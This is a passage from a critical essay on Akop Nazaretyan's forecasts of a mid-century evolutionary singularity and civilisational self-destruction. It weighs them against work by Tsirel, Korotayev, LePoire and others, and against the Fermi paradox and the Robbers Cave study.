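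Tsirel also tested whether the smooth curve means anything by making up dates. In one random series, the ratio between neighbouring gaps varied from 1.45 to 10.25, and in another from 1.26 to 13.86. Both still produced a hyperbola, with almost no loss in the quality of the fit. In a third series, some gaps grew longer towards the present, and the fit became only slightly worse. This happens because, in any list that thins out steadily into the past, an event from a billion years ago has neighbours hundreds of millions of years away, while one from a century ago has neighbours decades away. The frequency of events therefore rises roughly in inverse proportion to their distance from the present, whatever the events are.

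The constant factor may also mainly reflect how historians choose events. Tsirel suggests that people need a ratio of about 2.5 to 3 before they confidently see two things as different in scale, so they pick events spaced that way. For comparison, he plotted the stages into which geologists divide the last 541 million years, mainly by fossils. Only the five most recent points roughly follow a shrinking series. The earlier stages are broadly similar in length, with some tendency to be longer further back.

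He accepts that evolution has accelerated, but says the acceleration has been interrupted and uneven, and that such lists exaggerate it. Early entries mark the appearance of whole kingdoms of life, while later ones mark only new families or genera, yet all count equally. A Russian version of Panov's list even includes the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, giving it the same weight as the origin of life.

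Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, compiled the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's best-known graphs but does not accept Kurzweil's conclusion. Harper (2020) writes in *Fresh Look at the Global History* that Modis considers forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". Modis believes that complexity grew fastest around 2000 and has grown more slowly since.

A fitted curve also doesn't explain what causes the pattern. Panov wrote that his formula is not a theory of evolution and that nobody should use it for serious predictions of the far future. Nazaretyan did propose a cause: his law of delayed dysfunction implies that each solution leads to the next crisis. This might explain why crises keep coming, and perhaps why they come faster, but not why the gaps between them should shrink by the same factor for bacteria and for empires. Without an explanation for that constant factor, there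 is no basis for dating the singularity.

### Korotayev's slowdown

Korotayev takes the curve more seriously than Tsirel does, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Nazaretyan. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) compared Panov's list with the 27 milestones of Modis and Kurzweil. Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources, and long stretches of their lists have little in common. Korotayev converted each gap between turning points into a rate, in turning points per year, and looked for the limit date that gave the best fit.

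| List | Turning points per year (y) in year t | Limit date | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that an equation accounts for, so both fits are almost perfect. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev simplified the equations to y = C / (t* − t), with C close to 2. The simplified equation gives about one turning point per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per century around 1829. Each time the rate doubles, the speed at which it increases quadruples.

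Korotayev had doubted such lists but was persuaded when two independent ones gave the same result. Tsirel's experiment makes this agreement much weaker evidence, because almost any two lists of this kind would give similar curves. The two limit dates are close partly because both lists end in the recent past.

Korotayev interprets the limit date by analogy with world population growth. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years. If it had continued on that curve, it would have become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth left the hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the limit, and has been slowing since. Korotayev concludes that the singularity in the evolutionary curve likewise marks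 an inflection point, after which development slows over the long term, and that this slowdown has already begun.

The population figures show that a long hyperbolic trend can end quietly, but not that technology is slowing too. Korotayev cites research on declining innovation and economic growth, but nearly all of it predates 2021 and does not cover the recent rapid progress in artificial intelligence.

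He has since co-authored a more dramatic forecast. In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The World Is on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity"), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) expect human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029, followed by a fundamental change in how humanity evolves. They put the probability close to one and give the dates themselves as a reason. This is hard to reconcile with the slowdown, or with Korotayev's own warning that the close match between the limit dates is largely coincidence.

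### Life after an inflection point

Korotayev's conclusion raises the question of what a slowdown would be like, which David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory has studied for years. He has pointed out that in an S-shaped learning curve, only half of the discoveries have been made when growth is fastest, so a slowdown would still leave room for a great deal of progress.

LePoire argues in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that slower change could even be a relief, because rapid change makes skills obsolete, brings technology into use before anyone has tested it at scale, and gives the first benefits to those who can afford them. His title comes from early nuclear experiments in which physicists moved two halves of a plutonium core closer and closer together. Twice a tool slipped and the radiation was lethal. He thinks society may be running a similar experiment by letting change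 accelerate. How close society gets to the limit may depend on resources, and he considers how history would have gone without fossil fuels.

Korotayev and LePoire edited the main collection on the subject, *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, which Springer published in January 2020. It contains a chapter by Nazaretyan, "The 21st Century's 'Mysterious Singularity' in the Light of the Big History", which came out almost a year after his death. The contributors disagree widely. Snooks argues that the real trend is exponential, in which case there is no singularity. Sergey Dobrolyubov accepts the hyperbola in general but questions its last stretch, and his own model puts the singularity in the year 3930. In *The Singularity in Big History*, a summary of the book, Korotayev and LePoire caution that a trend towards a singularity does not mean that one will happen.

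If Korotayev's slowdown is real, it removes Nazaretyan's mid-century deadline and his main reason for expecting a break as large as the origin of life. He was right that the acceleration could not continue, but it can end gradually, over several decades, as population growth did. A slowdown would also allow a future that his attractors leave out, in which complexity continues to increase, but more slowly, and people remain recognisably human. His idea of techno-humanitarian balance does not depend on the acceleration, since a society with powerful weapons and weak restraint is in danger at any speed of evolution. But a slowdown would give societies more time to develop the restraint they need.

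## Threats to survival, the silence of the cosmos and his proposed remedy

Nazaretyan thought most forecasters misidentified the threats societies face. In *The Polyfurcation Century* he complained that they take a recent trend in a single field, such as economics, energy or population, and extend it indefinitely. Some then promise untroubled progress, while others expect the last century's wars to return. As an example, he reported that most participants in a 2016 discussion at the Nobel Peace Institute thought a new world war was inevitable this century and pictured it much like the wars of the 20th. A few months later Sweden reintroduced conscription. Nazaretyan saw this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a prediction that comes true because people act on it. He added that a prediction can also defeat itself, if a warning comes in time or if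 confidence in success makes people careless.

Nazaretyan wanted forecasters to look much further into the past and to combine fields from cosmology to psychology. This is reasonable advice for very long forecasts, but his example of Sweden's return to conscription weakens his case. The Swedish government reintroduced it because of Russian military activity in the region and a shortage of volunteers. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with tanks and artillery, and soldiers were soon fighting from trenches, so the people who had expected a 20th-century kind of war in Europe were partly right.

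### Menace, danger and risk

Nazaretyan defined a menace as anything that could harm a person or a society, and danger as the relation between a menace and people's readiness to withstand it. Risk, in his terms, is the probability that people's actions or inaction will increase the danger. Danger can therefore rise while the menace falls. He pointed out that the street has more menaces than the home, yet more accidents happen at home because people relax there. In *National Idea in the "Bifurcation Century"*, a 2016 essay on Russian politics, he added that an experienced soldier at the front is in less danger than a raw recruit. People can also increase the danger by overestimating a menace, if they come to feel doomed and helpless.

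The distinction is useful, though accidents at home are weak evidence for it. People spend most of their time at home, and small children and frail old people spend nearly all of theirs there, so many accidents would happen at home even if nobody relaxed.

Nazaretyan used the distinction to explain why he thought nuclear war was much less likely than in the 1950s and 1960s, although the warheads still existed. People had adjusted to them, and by the late 1970s the idea that nuclear war was unacceptable had entered the "mass subconscious". He worried more about threats that nobody had adjusted to yet.

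### What he was afraid of

One of these threats was destructive knowledge. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in 2000, the computer engineer Bill Joy wrote that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction on a similar scale with little more than knowledge. Nazaretyan agreed, arguing that the means of destruction get cheaper every year, more people have the education to use them, and governments are losing control of them.

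This threat creates a problem for techno-humanitarian balance, in which a society's restraint is measured partly by the cognitive complexity of its average member. The average matters less when one person can use a weapon without an army, because a society may then be only as safe as its least restrained member. So far, knowledge has rarely been enough to cause mass deaths. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained chemists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, and its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody.

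Joy also feared that intelligent robots would displace people. Nazaretyan did not adopt this part of the argument, and neither his 2017 nor his 2018 paper lists artificial intelligence escaping human control among the threats. He knew the debate, having reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of papers largely about superhuman machine intelligence, for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2014. The 2017 and 2018 papers mention thinking machines only as one half of the man–machine minds that might take evolution into space.

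Nazaretyan also thought that war was becoming harder to tell from peace. After the Nuremberg trials condemned aggressive war, governments avoided the word "war". By his count, states officially declared no more than four wars after 1945, and these were not the largest. One was the "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969. Up to 25 million people died in Cold War conflicts. The line between weapons and everyday technology, which had hardly existed in the Old Stone Age, was fading again. He concluded that civilisation could collapse without a world war and that most people would scarcely notice the decline beginning.

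Undeclared war is much older than he suggests. In an 1883 study of wars between 1700 and 1870, the British officer John Frederick Maurice found more than a hundred cases in which fighting began without a declaration and fewer than ten in which the declaration came first. The overlap between civilian and military technology is more plausibly new, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens.

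His third worry was political judgement. He compared the leaders of the 1970s and 1980s to chess grandmasters and their successors to weak players who cannot see two moves ahead. He blamed this decline on Western euphoria after the Cold War and the lack of a serious rival. He argued that people still thought in terms of two poles, so terrorist groups that the two blocs had once sponsored took the Soviet Union's place. He compared this to a Soviet campaign against wolves in the 1950s, after which feral dogs took over the wolves' territory. The dogs were more dangerous because they hated people and weren't afraid of fire.

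As evidence of the euphoria, he contrasted Western protests against the Gulf War in 1991 with public enthusiasm for bombing Yugoslavia in 1999. But in February 2003 millions of people in NATO countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq, in some of the largest demonstrations ever held. The grandmasters' record is also mixed. The Soviet leaders who invaded Afghanistan in 1979 belonged to that generation, and the 2016 essay itself presents the invasion as an American trap they fell into.

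### Could genetic load damage human brains by mid-century?

The last threat results from medical progress. Nazaretyan wrote that only a third of English children in the early 19th century lived past the age of five, while child mortality in rich countries is now below 1%. He also wrote that lifespans have quadrupled in two hundred years. People who would once have died young now have children, so harmful mutations build up in the population, a burden geneticists call genetic load. According to Nazaretyan, a linear extrapolation shows that this load could irreversibly affect human brains around the middle of this century unless people intervene, for example by genetic engineering.

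His figures make the change look larger than it was. About two-thirds of English children survived to the age of five, and life expectancy in England has roughly doubled since then.

Some geneticists take the underlying concern seriously. Michael Lynch, who studies mutation rates, argued in 2010 that industrial societies could expect a substantial loss of biological fitness over the next few centuries unless they found new means of genetic intervention. In 2016 he added that the brain is a particular concern because mutations in so many genes can affect it.

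But Lynch was writing about centuries, and mid-century was little more than one generation away when Nazaretyan made his claim. A child is born with about 70 new mutations, probably only a few of them harmful. Everyone already inherits several hundred mildly harmful variants, so one more generation makes little difference. The damage would also be reversible, since each new mutation begins in one person and nearly everyone else still has the intact version. Nazaretyan also made the mistake he criticised in other forecasters by extending a short trend in a single field along a straight line.

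### From even odds to worse

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. Nazaretyan wrote in 2017 that this had matched his own estimate but now looked "too optimistic", though he did not give a new number. From 2000 to 2010, violence killed about 500,000 people a year in a world of nearly seven billion, fewer than suicide did. He had hoped that films and computer games would go on absorbing aggression, and that future games would let people experience battle with all their senses. After 2011, he thought, the craving for small victorious wars spread to new regions and states began to abandon international law.

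His own bloodshed ratio hardly moved. For 2021 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded roughly 120,000 deaths in armed conflict and other organised violence. Together with that year's homicides, they come to about 0.00007 of the world's population, much the same as in the decade he had praised. That does not show that his pessimism was wrong. Given Cirillo and Taleb's point about rare, very large wars, the low count had also been a poor reason for his earlier optimism.

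### Why the cosmos might be silent

Nazaretyan thought that other planets had faced the same test. Around 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has seen any sign of it. Nazaretyan's answer goes like this:

1. No physical law limits how much matter and energy intelligence can learn to control.
2. Every possible course of evolution happens somewhere. He called this the implementation principle and attributed it to systems theory.
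3. Evolution therefore stops at an early stage on many planets, while a few produce technological civilisations.
4. A civilisation whose power outgrows its restraint destroys itself.
5. Very few civilisations, perhaps only one, keep the two in balance long enough to influence the cosmos.

Nazaretyan argued that the cosmos is silent because the other civilisations destroyed themselves or never advanced far enough. He called this process a universal natural selection of planetary civilisations, in which humanity takes part without knowing it.

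The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. The silence is puzzling as long as a surviving civilisation could do something visible from far away, such as building huge structures around its star. This helps Nazaretyan, because the premise as stated is doubtful. Space is expanding so fast that a signal sent today would never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away. David Deutsch, one of the physicists he cites, argues that people can achieve whatever the laws of physics allow, but this does not mean that the laws set no limits.

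The second premise might hold in an infinite universe, but "somewhere" could then be far beyond what we can observe. Within a single galaxy, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance per planet will probably never happen. Nazaretyan himself believed the first living cell was too improbable to have arisen repeatedly. He supposed that life began once and that meteorites carried it to every suitable planet in the galaxy, and he cited signs of life on Earth from before there were oceans. But zircon crystals suggest Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago, earlier than any accepted trace of life.

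Self-destruction also has to be almost universal to explain the silence, because a single survivor could spread across the galaxy. An unrestrained civilisation might even settle several star systems before its crisis came, and a war on one planet would then not destroy it. Natural selection is also the wrong name for the process. On Earth, societies could copy restraint from their neighbours, but civilisations that never make contact each have to solve the problem from the beginning.

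He suspected that even man–machine minds might need an enemy, which led him to consider the possibility that no civilisation can pass the test. In his view, sport, art and games relieve the craving for fear and hatred for a while, but people get bored and want the real thing. He compared this to a "self-destruction program" in the mind that prevents intelligence from spreading into space. If so, people could control the physical world better than their own minds, and every technological civilisation would eventually destroy itself.

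This is a large conclusion to draw from one species. Nazaretyan traced the craving to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, and there is no reason to expect the same structures in minds that evolved elsewhere. Even among people, loyalty and hatred are less closely linked than he feared. In a 1999 review of research, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer concluded that people often favour their own group without hostility towards others.

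Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave a rival answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which does not depend on civilisations destroying themselves. They argued that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses as if they were known facts. Suppose a civilisation arises at a star only if nine conditions are met, and the probability of each is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy then seems practically impossible. But if each probability is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

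The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how easily life begins. After accounting for this and for the lack of any detected civilization, the three researchers put the probability that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. If Nazaretyan was right that meteorites spread life through the galaxy, how easily life begins would matter less, but complex cells or intelligence could still be extremely rare.

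Astronomers have also searched very little so far. Jason Wright and two colleagues compared the share of possible radio signals that searches had covered by 2018 to a hot tub of water out of all the Earth's oceans. The silence is therefore weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and we can infer little from it about our own chances of survival.

### A common cause instead of a common enemy

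Nazaretyan thought that a shared enemy has directed aggression out of the group and given its members something to live for. By his law of delayed dysfunction, this old source of stability has become a danger, because modern weapons make conflict between groups too destructive. The ideologies of the 20th century have lost their appeal, and many people are turning to religious or national fundamentalism instead. As a remedy, *The Polyfurcation Century* proposes that a common cause could replace the shared enemy. People would cooperate against natural disorder or the effects of their own thoughtlessness, without needing a human enemy.

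His experimental evidence is the Robbers Cave study, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues carried out in 1954. They brought 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups lived apart for the first week. The researchers then set them against each other in a tournament with prizes, and within days the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility, and the meals turned into food fights.

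Next, the researchers arranged problems that affected both groups. The water supply failed, the boys had to pool their money to rent a film, and a truck meant to fetch food would not start, so both groups pulled it with a rope. Hostility fell over several days. The share of Rattlers' chosen friends who were Eagles rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of Eagles' chosen friends who were Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23%. Most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

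This supports Nazaretyan's idea, but only on a small scale. Adults created both the quarrel and the problems that ended it, and the boys had no history of bloodshed or rival claims to land. In an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had found that a common enemy also reduced hostility for a time, but he rejected this method because it only enlarges the conflict. At another camp, in 1953, described in Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018), the boys made friends before he divided them and refused to turn on each other when the staff provoked them. That outcome weakens the case for Sherif's account of how easily groups become hostile and also counts against Nazaretyan's fear that people cannot do without enemies.

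Nazaretyan drew his political evidence from the nuclear agreements of the 1960s. In the Moscow treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He thought such coalitions were new in history because they were directed against the "faceless" threat of total collapse. France and China did not sign the treaty, but public pressure later led them to give up atmospheric tests too.

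The treaty was an achievement, but the signatories remained enemies. They moved their tests underground, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The eradication of smallpox supports his argument better. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American directed the programme that ended the disease in 1977. Both cases suggest that states can work for a common cause while keeping their national identities and even their rivalries, which is less than Nazaretyan wanted but easier to achieve.

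### The teaching programme and Russia's mission

*The Polyfurcation Century* grew out of an invitation from the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm to write about the challenges facing humanity, and it ends with a plan. Nazaretyan wanted an international network of clubs and public universities, possibly under the foundation and UNESCO, to teach people that humanity has one future. He estimated that organising it would take about half a year and that a full campaign could start a year later. The syllabus has three parts:

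- The first presents the evolution of the cosmos, life and humanity as one process.
- The second covers human history as a relationship between technology and restraint. Students learn what happened to societies that lost the balance, and they read thinkers who imagined solidarity without enemies. One is the 19th-century Russian writer Vladimir Odoyevsky, who advised asking of any event how it might be useful to humanity, then to one's country, then to family and friends, and only then to oneself.
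- The third deals with possible futures, and is meant to show that no nation or religion can have a separate one. Exercises would help people find meaning without either an enemy or a "Heavenly Lord".

Teachers would appeal to politicians' ambition, by showing them that the first to campaign on humanity's common future could win international support.

The plan includes no evidence that such a course changes how people behave, and the Robbers Cave study suggests that it may not. The boys in that study changed when they worked on a problem that neither group could solve alone, not when they watched films together. A programme based on that result would give people from rival countries joint practical tasks, with lectures as a supplement. The third part also relies on calculations of the mid-century singularity, which many people would have good reason to doubt.

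Two years earlier, in the essay on Russia's national idea, Nazaretyan had argued that the Soviet Union deserved much of the credit for the world's survival in the 1960s, and that Russia could play the same preserving role in this century. He once told an audience that without Russia there would have been no 21st century. He believed that people still thought in terms of two poles, so some responsible power had to fill the place that terrorists had taken until the world could become a network without centres of force. He thought Russia was suited to this because it had an old sense of mission.

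He wanted Russia to be democratic, and he rejected appeals to patriotism and Orthodoxy, asking instead what the country could do for civilisation as a whole. He criticised the "patriotic" frenzy on Russian television during the 2014 conflict in Ukraine, which he thought drove away sympathisers abroad. But he blamed American politicians for inflaming the crisis, and he wrote about Russia's conduct mainly as a failure of publicity. The mission he proposed for Russia was to balance American ambitions, so it still depended on an opponent. That mission is hard to reconcile with his 2018 paper, where he called it absurd to speak of a "national destiny" apart from that of world civilisation.

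Russia has since moved away from the role he imagined. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its leaders repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests.
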